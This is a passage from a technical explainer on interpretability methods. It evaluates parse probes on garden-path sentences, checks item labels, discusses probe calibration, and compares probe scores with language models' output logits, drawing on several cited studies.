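where the last two versions have a comma after the verb. Suppose a good probe returns 0.6 after "hunted" without a comma and 0.05 in the other three versions. The contrast is 0.55 − 0 = 0.55. A probe that looks only at the verb returns 0.6 after "hunted" and 0.05 after "slept", with or without the comma, so its contrast is 0.55 − 0.55 = 0.

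Disambiguating cues do not always help readers equally. *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (Maina-Kilaas and Levy, 2026) compared two ways of disambiguating NP/Z sentences such as "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy changed", either adding a comma after "adapt" or giving "adapt" a different object. In one experiment, readers built each sentence by choosing between two words at every step. The garden-path effect was nearly five times as large for items with the extra object as for items with the comma (374 against 80 milliseconds in the paper's statistical model), so the comma seems to have removed much less of the difficulty.

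However, these were different sentences, and the task may have encouraged people to ignore the comma, which appeared with both word choices. In a second experiment, people pressed a button to reveal each word, and every item came in both versions. The two cues then worked about equally well.

### How unambiguous are the items?

Some of the verbs in Hanna and Mueller's examples don't fully exclude the structure they are meant to rule out. "Said" is supposed to exclude an object, but people say words and prayers, so "The guitarist said the song" is odd, though not clearly impossible. "Wrote" is supposed to exclude a clause, but "The guitarist wrote the song was too long" is passable as a report of what she put in a letter. "Played" would be safer. To exclude an object in NP/S sentences, Ding used "hoped", which is a better choice than "said" because "The guitarist hoped the song" is ungrammatical.

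"Arrived" raises a different problem because a noun can depend on it without being its object, as "morning" does in "After the politician arrived the next morning". The probe's links aren't labeled as objects or expressions of time, so a test sentence has to rule out any link between the verb and the noun. "Arrived the bill" does so because a bill is not a time. The sentence's label applies to this pair of words, and could become false if someone reused the verb with another noun.

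Even with "rejected", the link to "bill" is not quite certain. The fragment could continue as "After the politician rejected the bill amendments", where "amendments" is the object and "bill" only modifies it. Any fragment that ends at a noun leaves this possibility open, so the correct probability for a required link is slightly below 1.

Other verb lists have similar problems. Ding lists twelve intransitive verbs that "cannot take an object", including "slept", "sneezed" and "rested". Most are safe, but "rested" can take an object, as in "The rider rested her horse". *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of GPT-2, lists "escaped" as intransitive, but it can also take an object, as in "The burglar escaped the police".

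The same study shows why the rest of the sentence needs checking too. It has 15 pairs, such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" in place of "struggled", and gives GPT-2's surprisal at a word that should settle the structure. For "took", surprisal was 5.4 after "struggled" and 11.6 after "scratched", as expected. But for the pairs slept/ignored, cried/woke and purred/bit, surprisal was lower after the transitive verb. The words measured in those pairs were "standing", "in" and "sitting". All three can follow an object, as in "ignored the man standing by the door", so they don't settle the structure, and those results are no evidence that GPT-2 misjudged the verbs.

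Label errors lower the score of a good probe. Suppose 3 of the 24 items labeled as forbidding a link actually allow it, and a probe rightly gives the link 0.8 on those three and 0 on the other 21. Its mean on the "forbidden" items is then 3 × 0.8 / 24 = 0.1, so its discrimination is at most 0.9.

Verb norms would catch the worst cases. They record how often a verb occurs with a noun object, with a clause or with neither, in a large body of text or when people complete a fragment. In a 2006 experiment that Ding builds on, van Gompel and colleagues had people complete fragments such as "While the nurse washed". About three in ten completions gave the verb an object, which confirms that verbs like "washed" are ambiguous. Norms are less useful for showing that a reading is impossible. If none of 50 people gives "arrived" an object, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, using the usual 95%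 confidence limit.

Human judgements can test the excluded reading directly. People could rate "The politician arrived the bill" as a complete sentence, where "the bill" can only be the object of "arrived". If they accept it, the item is mislabelled. Ratings of "The guitarist wrote the song was too long" would test whether "wrote" excludes a clause. Hanna and Mueller describe no norms or ratings for their verbs, so the labels rest on their own judgement.

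Comprehension questions offer another check. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) paired every difficult sentence with a version without the difficulty, showed each participant one of the two, and asked a question about it. If people still misunderstand the easy version, something other than the ambiguity is causing trouble. The same check works on models. Ding compared models' answers about garden-path sentences with their later behaviour, but only for the ten models that answered questions about unambiguous controls correctly.

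### A semantic-role probe that failed on known answers

In *BERT Shows Garden Path Effects*, Irwin, Wilson and Marantz (2023) tested probes for semantic roles on both garden-path and unambiguous sentences. They studied four models of the BERT family, whose hidden states reflect the whole sentence. Semantic roles include the agent, who does something, and the goal, to whom something goes. In "The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team", somebody tossed the ball to the player, so "player" is the goal of "tossed" and the agent of "interfered". Adding "who was" before "tossed" makes the first role explicit.

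They trained separate linear probes for agents and goals on PropBank, a collection of text annotated with semantic roles. Half of the training examples for each probe had the role. For each model they kept the layer where the goal probe did best. On held-out text, the goal probe for BERT-base was 76% accurate, with a selectivity of 28 percentage points. The goal probes for the two RoBERTa models were 63% and 66% accurate.

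The test set had 24 sentences in each of four conditions. Half of the conditions used garden-path sentences, with and without "who was". The others put the main verb first, as in "The other team interfered with the player who was tossed the ball". There, the first noun is an agent but not a goal. The goal probe should therefore give a high probability to the first noun in the garden-path sentences and a low one when the main verb comes first. Discrimination follows from the averages that Irwin and colleagues published for the versions with "who was":

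| Model | Garden path without "who was" | Garden path with "who was" (goal) | Main verb first, with "who was" (not a goal) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.119 | −0.009 |
| BERT-large | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.815 | 0.049 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.320 | 0.368 | 0.367 | 0.001 |

The probes barely distinguish goals from other nouns in this position. Taken alone, the garden-path results would suggest that BERT-base, at 0.099, had failed to identify the player's role and that RoBERTa-base, at 0.838, had analyzed the sentence correctly. Irwin and colleagues discounted the RoBERTa-base result because the model also gave a high probability to nouns that were not goals. But they took the low figures for the BERT models as a possible sign of the interference between roles that troubles human readers. The same reasoning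 counts against that interpretation, since the figures stay just as low when "who was" removes the ambiguity.

The probe may be responding mostly to word order, which Irwin and colleagues list among the possible shortcuts. For the second noun, the goal probe for BERT-base returned 0.72 when the noun was the goal of "tossed" and 0.82 in the garden-path sentences, where it was not. Some of those nouns, like the cashier in "smiled at the cashier", might count as a goal of the main verb. A good score on PropBank did not reveal this reliance on word order, probably because word order is a fairly reliable guide to roles in ordinary text.

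Adding "who was" did change the models' own answers. Irwin and colleagues gave the same kind of sentence to versions of the models trained for question answering and asked what the first noun did. BERT-large answered 2.5% of these questions correctly without "who was" and 87.5% with it. The 74 human participants answered 32% and 84% correctly. The human result supports the labels, although accuracy on other questions about the unambiguous garden-path sentences ranged from 83% to 95%, so some readers answered incorrectly even without the ambiguity.

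## What a parse probe did on unambiguous sentences, and why excluded readings kept some probability

Hanna and Mueller gave Pythia-70m all three versions of each sentence and recorded the model's next-word prediction and, separately, the parse probe's output. On most of the unambiguous versions, the probe preferred the correct analysis but left some probability, called residual probability, on the analysis that the verb had ruled out. Even a perfect probe would produce part of this because of the way the parser works. The rest is an error that may not come from the probe.

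### The model's own predictions

For the output test, they chose one next token to stand for each reading: "was" for the non-GP reading, and for the GP reading a comma after NP/Z fragments or a full stop after NP/S fragments. The measure is the difference

$$d = p(\text{comma or full stop}) - p(\text{was})$$

so a positive value favours the GP reading.

Swapping the verb moved $d$ in the right direction for both types, up for verbs like "rejected" and down for verbs like "arrived". On the ambiguous versions, $d$ was positive for NP/Z and negative for NP/S. People also have less trouble when an NP/S sentence turns out to have the non-GP reading than when an NP/Z sentence does.

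The result was weakest for NP/Z sentences with an intransitive verb, where $d$ fell only to about zero. After fragments like "After the politician arrived the bill", the model on average gave a comma about the same probability as "was". Hanna and Mueller suggest two reasons. First, writers would normally put a comma after "arrived", and with that comma the model does favor the non-GP reading. Second, "was" is only one of many words that could continue the sentence on that reading, though using larger sets of words in early runs didn't change the results. A comma after "bill" is also imperfect evidence of the GP reading, because a comma can follow a subject, as in "the bill, by then a month late, was ...".

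Gemma-2-2b, a much larger model, showed the same preferences on the ambiguous versions. The probe results below come from Pythia-70m alone.

### The probe on ambiguous fragments

Hanna and Mueller trained one probe on the hidden states of each of the model's six layers and one on its embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. On ambiguous NP/Z fragments, the probes mostly favoured the object link, labelled LEFT-ARC. On NP/S fragments, they favoured GEN. In both cases, the other of these two actions still had moderate probability, while RIGHT-ARC had little. The pattern held at every layer except the last.

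The graph of these results starts with the embeddings, which contain no information about the surrounding words. A probe on the embeddings of "signed" and "bill" therefore has only those two words to work from. If it already favours a link for NP/Z and GEN for NP/S, it has learned that "signed" tends to take an object and that "knew" often introduces a clause. Knowing these facts about verbs is not evidence that the model has analysed the sentence.

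The last layer is also a poor guide because the probe there had an unusually low attachment score on newspaper text. Hanna and Mueller take this to mean that the probe fails to capture the direction of links. Direction is what distinguishes the probe's actions, so how it divides probability between them on garden-path fragments means little.

### The probe on unambiguous fragments

The test on sentences with a known analysis is in an appendix. The probe mostly favoured the correct action:

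| Fragment | Model's next token | Probe's preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| NP/Z, ambiguous ("signed") | Comma over "was" | Object link |
| NP/Z, GP only ("rejected") | Shifts further towards the comma | Object link |
| NP/Z, non-GP only ("arrived") | Comma and "was" about equal | Should be GEN, but the probe did badly |
| NP/S, ambiguous ("knew") | "Was" over full stop | GEN |
| NP/S, GP only ("wrote") | Shifts towards the full stop | Object link |
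| NP/S, non-GP only ("said") | Shifts further towards "was" | GEN |

The NP/S rows are the best evidence for the probe. Its top answer changed from GEN to the object link when "wrote" replaced "knew", so it was not just returning a fixed answer for that type of sentence. In the NP/Z rows, its top answer was the object link for both "signed" and "rejected", and it did poorly on "arrived", the only verb that required a different answer.

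In most conditions, both actions kept some probability, although the verb was supposed to exclude one reading. Hanna and Mueller published these results as average curves by layer. They gave no table of values and no results for individual sentences, so the numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

They write that "the model struggles" with the intransitive NP/Z fragments, perhaps because these are the least plausible ones. They measured the probe here, but the wording may still be right, because Pythia-70m's own predictions on the same fragments hardly favoured the non-GP reading either. If the model's hidden states represent "the bill" as a possible object of "arrived", then a probe that assigns the link a substantial probability is decoding them correctly, and the weakness is in the model. A probe can therefore get a test sentence's parse wrong either because it decodes the hidden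 states badly or because the hidden states are wrong.

### The features behind the predictions

Hanna and Mueller also looked for the internal components that drive the model's predictions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few active features from a large set, here 32,768 for each part of the model. Many of these features respond to something recognisable. In Pythia-70m, one feature was active mainly on object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases, another wherever a subordinate clause could end, and another on the subjects of embedded clauses. In the lower layers, most of the important features each detected one particular word.

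To find the important features, they estimated how much $d$ depends on each one:

$$\text{effect} \approx a \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the feature's activation, how strongly it responds to the text, and the derivative measures how fast $d$ changes with $a$. For better accuracy, they averaged the derivative over several values between zero and the actual activation. This gave 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S. The lists are incomplete, since keeping only the listed features and the model's earliest stages reproduced 20% of the model's preference for NP/S and 348% for NP/Z. They think the NP/Z list probably lacks many features that favour the GP reading.

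They then changed the features directly. For NP/Z, they turned subject detectors up to 2.0 and object detectors down to zero at the final noun, and adjusted the detectors for clause endings to match. This made "was" more likely than the comma, reversing the original result. The opposite kind of edit on NP/S sentences made the full stop more likely than "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The edits also worked on almost 16,000 sentences from the larger benchmark by Huang and colleagues, although the features came from 24 sentences of each type.

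In Gemma-2-2b, the equivalent edits also reversed the preference, but the NP/S result shows that a reversal can leave both continuations unlikely. The probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to one in a billion, so the model assigned over 99% of its probability to other tokens. Hanna and Mueller point out that some other continuations had probably become more likely than either.

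These experiments are good evidence that subject and object features influence what Pythia-70m predicts. To test separately whether the model holds both readings at once, Hanna and Mueller checked which features were active on the ambiguous fragments. For each reading, more than half of the features were active, and average activations were between 0.27 and 0.41. They argue that this is meaningful because any given feature is inactive on almost all text.

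But almost all text is the wrong comparison, because an object detector might respond somewhat to any noun that comes soon after a verb, including "bill" in "arrived the bill". They report these activations only for ambiguous fragments, whereas they also tested the probe on unambiguous sentences. If the object detectors were just as active after "arrived", their activity after "signed" would not show that the model was representing a possible object there.

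The same method can test whether the probe relies on the features that drive the model's predictions. For each layer, Hanna and Mueller compared their list of features that mattered for prediction with an equally long list of those that most influenced the probe's choice between the object link and GEN. In the embeddings, 60 to 80% of the features on the first list were also on the second. In layers 3 and 4, which contain the more abstract grammatical features, the overlap was 35 to 45%. They compare these figures with an overlap near zero for random features.

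That baseline is too easy to beat. An inactive feature has $a = 0$, so its estimated effect is zero and it can't appear on either list. Only a small share of the 32,768 features are active on a given fragment, and two lists drawn at random from those would overlap more. The high overlap in the embeddings is also unsurprising, since the features there mostly detect individual words, and both the model and the probe depend on which verb and noun they receive. The overlap in layers 3 and 4 is more informative, and suggests that the probe picks up some of the grammatical information the model uses, along with a good deal that matters less for the model's predictions.

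Removing features had little effect on comprehension questions, which they tested only on Gemma-2-2b. Accuracy on NP/S questions stayed at 83.3% or rose to 85.4%, whichever group of features they removed. Accuracy changed most on NP/Z questions when they removed features that favour the non-GP reading of MV/RR sentences. They describe this change as an increase, but their table shows a fall from 70.9% to 60.4%. There were two questions for each of 24 sentences, so the fall amounts to five answers.

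### Why GEN can be correct after "rejected the bill"

When the verb requires an object, residual probability on GEN need not indicate an error, because the parser must process a noun's own dependents before linking the noun to the verb.

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example "Book the flight through Houston", where the parser reads "through Houston" before it links "flight" to "book".

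"After the politician rejected the bill" can also continue with "that the senate had passed", "on immigration" or "and the budget", and in each case GEN is the correct action at "bill". The probe has no access to the words that follow, so it has to give GEN some probability.

Suppose 30% of objects in the training text have a dependent that comes later. Among 100 training examples with the same hidden states, 70 then have the object link as their label and 30 have GEN. If the probe gives the link a probability of $p$ and GEN the rest, its average training loss is

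$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln (1-p)$$

The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$\frac{0.7}{p} = \frac{0.3}{1-p} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.7$$

Training therefore pushes the probe towards 70% for the link and 30% for GEN, even though the verb leaves no doubt about the structure. A probe that gave the link 99% would have a loss of 1.39, compared with 0.61 for one that gave it 70%.

(Compounds such as "the bill amendments" don't add to the 30%. There, "the" has to wait for "amendments", so it sits between "rejected" and "bill" on the stack, and the parser never has to decide about that pair.)

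In general, let $q$ be the probability that the noun is the verb's object, and $m$ the share of such objects with a later dependent. By the earlier formula for GEN, a calibrated probe gives the link action $q(1-m)$ and GEN the rest. With $m$ = 0.3, this gives:

| Fragment | Probability of the GP reading ($q$) | Link action | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rejected the bill" | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| "signed the bill", if the model favours an object | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
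| "signed the bill", if it leans slightly that way | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| "arrived the bill" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a deduction from the definition of the parser, and the 30% is an assumption. Hanna and Mueller don't discuss later modifiers as a cause of residual probability. They compare the results with an ideal in which each verb rules out the other reading. The verb "rejected" does rule out the non-GP reading, but not the action they use to represent it.

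The table also shows that a probe can prefer GEN even when the GP reading is more likely. With $m$ = 0.3, this happens whenever $q$ is between 0.5 and about 0.71. The probe's preference for GEN on ambiguous NP/S fragments is therefore weaker evidence for the non-GP reading than it seems, though the model's preference for "was" also supports that reading.

To check how much of the residual probability comes from modifiers, a researcher could count them in the treebank. A researcher could also replace the noun with a pronoun. "After the politician rejected it" leaves little room for a modifier, so GEN should fall close to zero. The most thorough fix is to retrain the probe on a different label, whether the noun depends on the verb in the complete tree. Later modifiers don't change that label, so a calibrated probe would return $q$ itself.

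### Why this does not excuse links after "arrived"

Modifiers can only move probability from the link action to GEN. If the noun is not the verb's object, $q$ is zero, so the correct link probability is zero for any value of $m$. In "After the politician arrived the bill that the senate had passed was signed", a modifier follows "bill", and GEN is still correct. Modifiers therefore can't explain any substantial link probability after "arrived".

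The softmax function explains why an excluded reading's probability stays above zero, but not why it is large enough to stand out on a graph, because softmax can bring an impossible action's probability very close to zero. The probes could do this in practice, since RIGHT-ARC, which is as wrong as the object link on these fragments, always had a low probability.

The training text is a more likely explanation. The probe learned from the Wall Street Journal, where a noun phrase directly after a verb is usually linked to that verb. This is often true even when the verb is intransitive, since financial news has many sentences like "The shares rose three points". Edited prose rarely puts the subject of a new clause directly after an intransitive verb without a comma.

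When one outcome is this common, even a calibrated probe needs strong evidence to predict the other. Suppose 95% of comparable verb-noun pairs in the newspaper have a link. Suppose also that the hidden states contain a cue that the verb takes no object, which is present in 90% of the pairs without a link but also, misleadingly, in 10% of the pairs with one. Leaving modifiers aside, the probability of a link when the cue is present is

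$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 0.68$$

Although the cue is evidence against a link, a probe perfectly calibrated on newspaper text should still give the link a probability of 68%. In a test set where half of the items exclude the link, the correct probability given the same cue would be 10%. The probe would look badly wrong on the test items because it had learned the newspaper's frequencies accurately.

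That leaves the possibility that the model's hidden states represent "the bill" as a likely object of "arrived". Pythia-70m is very small, and its output probabilities also support this explanation. The unambiguous items can show that the link probability is too high, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the probe or the model is responsible.

### Calibration

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right: among all the cases to which it gives 70%, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by probability and compute

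$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean probability}_b \right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. By a common rule of thumb, an ECE below 0.05 is good.

Calibration is independent of ranking accuracy, so a probe can score every true statement above every false one and still return badly wrong probabilities.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found a large gap between ranking and calibration. They trained linear probes on four language models to distinguish correct from incorrect medical statements, and tested them on four styles of writing, from textbook prose to internet slang. On the textbook style used in training, a correct statement scored higher than an incorrect one 77.5% of the time, averaged over the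 models. But the mean ECE across all models and styles was 0.341, which is as bad as if statements with a score of 0.9 were correct only 56% of the time.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect statements. For one of the models, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. The same score can therefore mean different things when only the wording changes, and 0.5 is not a natural boundary. Platt scaling, which passes the raw score through a fitted S-shaped curve, reduced the mean ECE to 0.135. This was a big improvement, but 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style still had an ECE above 0.05.

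Other probes are much better calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.044 for a probe that predicted whether a model's forecasts would turn out correct, compared with 0.093 for the confidence the model stated in words. On questions from two unfamiliar sources, the probe's ECE rose to 0.064 and 0.140, so a probe can be well calibrated on text like its training data and less so elsewhere.

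The type of probe may also matter. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. On factual and logical questions, the probes' ECE was 0.17 to 0.20 lower than that of the models' stated confidence. Kale also tried nonlinear probes but kept the linear ones because they consistently performed best. The parse probe is nonlinear. It also has a different task and far more training examples than the medical probes, so none of these figures applies directly to it.

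Hanna and Mueller checked their probes with attachment scores, which don't measure calibration. Eisape and colleagues reported the original probe's perplexity, which does penalise misplaced confidence, but only on average over newspaper text.

A researcher can recalibrate a probe without retraining it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. It fits a second, simpler classifier on held-out labelled statements to turn the probe's three raw scores into probabilities. The method would also suit the parse probe, which has three scores too. But if the labelled examples came from the Wall Street Journal, the new probabilities would again be calibrated for that newspaper's text. Recalibrating for garden-path fragments requires garden-path fragments with known answers, and the unambiguous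 versions provide them.

### Reading an ambiguous score against two anchors

Even without a full recalibration, the unambiguous versions give the ambiguous scores a scale. The two means behind the discrimination score serve as anchors: $A_R$ for the items that require the link and $A_F$ for the items that forbid it. An ambiguous score $x$ then has the relative position

$$r = \frac{x - A_F}{A_R - A_F}$$

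which is 0 if the score matches the forbidden items and 1 if it matches the required ones.

Suppose a probe gives the link 0.65 after verbs like "rejected" and 0.25 after verbs like "arrived". The same scores then look quite different on the new scale:

| Link probability on the ambiguous item | GEN (ignoring RIGHT-ARC) | Relative position | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.93 | Almost the same as when an object is certain |
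| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Halfway between the anchors |
| 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.08 | Almost the same as when an object is impossible |

Only 3 of GEN's 38 percentage points in the top row need explaining, and only 3 of the link's 28 in the bottom row. We can conclude that the model represents both readings only if the scores on ambiguous sentences differ clearly from both anchors, not just because both actions get moderate probability.

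For a calibrated probe, the anchors also remove the effect of later modifiers. With $m$ = 0.3, the anchors are 0.7 and 0, and an ambiguous item with $q$ = 0.6 scores 0.42. Its relative position between the anchors is 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6, which equals $q$. The correction works only if objects of "signed" take later modifiers as often as objects of "rejected".

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) deals with a similar problem. It uses a probe trained on plain statements to test models in a chat format. The change of format shifted the probe's scores up or down but preserved the direction that separates true from false, so the paper reports differences in scores between conditions instead of the scores themselves.

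Relative positions become unstable when the anchors are close together. For example, if the anchors are 0.55 and 0.45, an ambiguous score of 0.52 has a position of 0.7. If the lower anchor is really 0.50, the position drops to 0.4. With 24 items per condition, an error of 0.05 in an anchor is quite possible, so a probe with low discrimination can't support precise claims about ambiguous sentences.

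The scale also isn't linear in the hidden states. Suppose the link's raw score exceeds GEN's by 3 on the required items and falls short by 1 on the forbidden ones. An ambiguous item halfway between them would have a lead of 1. Ignoring RIGHT-ARC, softmax gives the link a probability of 0.95 on the required items, 0.27 on the forbidden ones and 0.73 on the ambiguous one. On the probability scale, the ambiguous item is therefore 0.68 of the way from the forbidden items to the required ones, instead of 0.5. Researchers could compare raw scores instead, but it isn't obvious which scale better reflects the weight of a reading in the model.

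Another problem is that the published curves show only averages. If the model held both readings on all 24 ambiguous fragments, the mean position might be 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the model committed fully to the GP reading on 12 fragments and to the non-GP reading on the other 12. The positions of individual sentences would distinguish these cases, since they would cluster around 0.5 in the first case and around 0 and 1 in the second.

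### Why the result is not the model's degree of belief

Calibration compares the probe's output with the labels in a treebank, not with anything in the model. So even if the probe were perfectly calibrated, a relative position of 0.6 wouldn't show that the model assigns 60% probability to the GP reading.

Suppose that the only useful information in a layer's hidden states is which verb the sentence contains, and that 70% of the relevant noun phrases after "signed" in the newspaper are its objects. Leaving modifiers aside, a calibrated probe returns 0.7 for every such fragment. It would still return 0.7, and still be calibrated, whether the model went on to predict words as if an object were 95% likely or 50% likely. The probe's probability describes what a researcher can infer about the sentence from the hidden states, which can be more or less than what the model infers from them.

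The same doubt applies to probes for truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that its probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

The parse probe has the further limitation that it scores a single parser action. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, define syntactic belief as a probability distribution over complete dependency trees, given the words so far. The probability of the object link is then the sum over all the trees that contain it:

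$$P(\text{link} \mid \text{words so far}) = \sum_{t \,\ni\, \text{link}} P(t \mid \text{words so far})$$

This sum includes trees in which "bill" has a later modifier as well as trees in which it has none, so it avoids the problem with GEN. Zhou and colleagues also trained their parser on unfinished sentences, by cutting each training sentence at a random point and masking the rest. That makes its output a much better candidate for the probability of a reading. But these probabilities come from a parser built on RoBERTa and fine-tuned to predict trees, so they don't show how much weight Pythia-70m gives to either reading when it predicts the next word.

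## When the probe and the model's output probabilities disagree

A parse probe and the language model's next-word predictions can favour different readings of the same fragment. Hanna and Mueller remark that their probe tracks the validity of a reading less closely than Pythia-70m's outputs do. The two sets of probabilities are about different things, so we need to put them on a common scale before deciding which to believe.

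The probe divides its probability among three labels learned from annotated newspaper text, while Pythia-70m spreads its probability over about 50,000 tokens, none of which is a label for a reading. The experimenter therefore picks one or two tokens to stand for each reading, such as "was" and a comma, and the result depends on that choice.

Suppose the model gives the non-GP reading of "After the politician signed the bill" a weight of 0.6 and the GP reading 0.4. On the non-GP reading, the next word is "was" only 10% of the time, because "would", "became" and many other verbs also fit. On the GP reading, a comma follows half the time. Leaving aside other routes to these tokens,

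$$P(\text{was}) = 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06 \qquad P(\text{comma}) = 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$$

The comma is more likely, so the output seems to favour the GP reading even though the model gives it less weight than the other reading. A probe that correctly put 40% on the GP reading would appear to contradict the model.

Unambiguous sentences allow a fairer comparison of the probe and the output, because a researcher can measure how well each one ranks them. The usual metric is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive item scores above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The probe's score is the probability of the object link, and the output's score is the logit margin, the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two competing tokens.

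The AUC does not change if we add a constant to every score. If the margins are 5 and 4 on two items that require the link and 3 and 2 on two that forbid it, the AUC is 1, even though all four margins are positive, so the model would choose the comma every time. Hanna and Mueller's averages for NP/Z sentences look a little like this. The preference for the comma fell only to about zero after verbs like "arrived", so zero was a poor threshold for separating the two readings.

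### What could cause a disagreement

There are at least four possible causes, and they predict different results on sentences with a known analysis:

| Cause | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe is wrong | Low | High | A probe trained on more suitable text does better |
| The chosen tokens miss the reading | High | Low | Other tokens rank the items well |
| The model holds information it does not use | High | Low for all sensible tokens | Editing that information leaves the output unchanged |
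| The output has a bad threshold | High | High | Almost all margins fall on the same side of zero |

If both AUCs are low, the model may lack the information being tested for, or both methods may be unable to detect it. The causes can also occur together.

The choice of tokens can cause the disagreement, because two logits contain only a small part of the information in the output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. Linear probes trained on the top two final logits, for "yes" and "no", mainly detected things that affect the answer, such as noise added to the image. Probes trained on more logits could also predict the object's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. A low AUC for "was" against a comma is therefore weak evidence that the output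 lacks information about the reading. But a classifier trained on hundreds of logits is itself a probe, and the information it finds may not affect which word the model produces.

### A model that answered "yes" 1,200 times

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a disagreement caused mostly by the threshold. They gave language models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked them to answer, in one word, whether the conclusion followed (YES or NO).

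The premises came from 30 patterns of logical proof, each written out in 20 subject areas, which gave 600 valid conclusions. A language model made an invalid version of each conclusion with a single edit to its meaning, such as negating it or swapping two nouns, and a separate check confirmed that the edited conclusion did not follow from the premises. Each of the 1,200 trials therefore had an exact label, and the prompt set the two answer tokens.

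Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, and changing the order of the options in the prompt made no difference. But a linear probe on its hidden states ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 proof patterns and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for every pattern, so the probe could not succeed by memorising patterns.

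Most of the information about the answer had reached the model's output. The margin between the logits for YES and NO, which can be computed without a probe or any training, had an AUC of 0.887. The evidence above is therefore not enough to conclude that the model represents the answer internally but leaves it out of its output.

When the model must choose between the two tokens, it answers YES if the margin $m$ is above zero. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If margins were normally distributed, only about one in half a million would be negative, so, unsurprisingly, none of the 1,200 was negative.

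The repair is to answer YES only if

$$m > \tau$$

with the threshold $\tau$ chosen on 29 proof patterns and tested on the thirtieth. It averaged 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Placing the threshold at the median margin gave the same accuracy without using any individual labels, because the researchers knew that half of the conclusions were valid. Estimating it from prompts with placeholder content did not work well (55.9%).

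No threshold could have done much better than 81%. The average margins for valid and invalid conclusions were $d'$ = 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.89 \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right) \approx 0.81$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Both results match the measurements, so the remaining errors come from overlap between the two groups. The best direction that a probe found in the hidden states separated the groups by 2.28 standard deviations. The model's own readout was therefore somewhat worse than it could have been.

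Larger models had much less to repair:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free-text answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Free-text accuracy dropped at 8B because the model's response contained neither YES nor NO in 113 of the 1,200 trials, not because of the threshold.

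The probe's advantage at 4B and 8B was small but statistically significant. The 4B model answered 82 trials incorrectly, and the probe got 52 of them (63.4%) right. The probe made 60 errors overall (95.0% accuracy), so although it was more accurate than the model on average, it must have got about 30 trials wrong that the model answered correctly.

### What moves the threshold

If a bad threshold explains the model's answers, changes to the prompt should affect accuracy mainly by moving the margins up or down together. Villuri and colleagues tested this on five models, varying the wording, answer labels and option order for a total of 120 combinations. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUC.

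Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as fitting a threshold. It moved the 0.6B model's average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to about 82%, while the ranking of trials by margin stayed largely the same. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold could achieve that accuracy, so the reasoning must have improved the ranking too.

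The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it ranked the items in nearly perfect reverse order. Changing the threshold can't correct this. Unambiguous items make such a reversal obvious, just as they would reveal that the names LEFT-ARC and RIGHT-ARC had been swapped.

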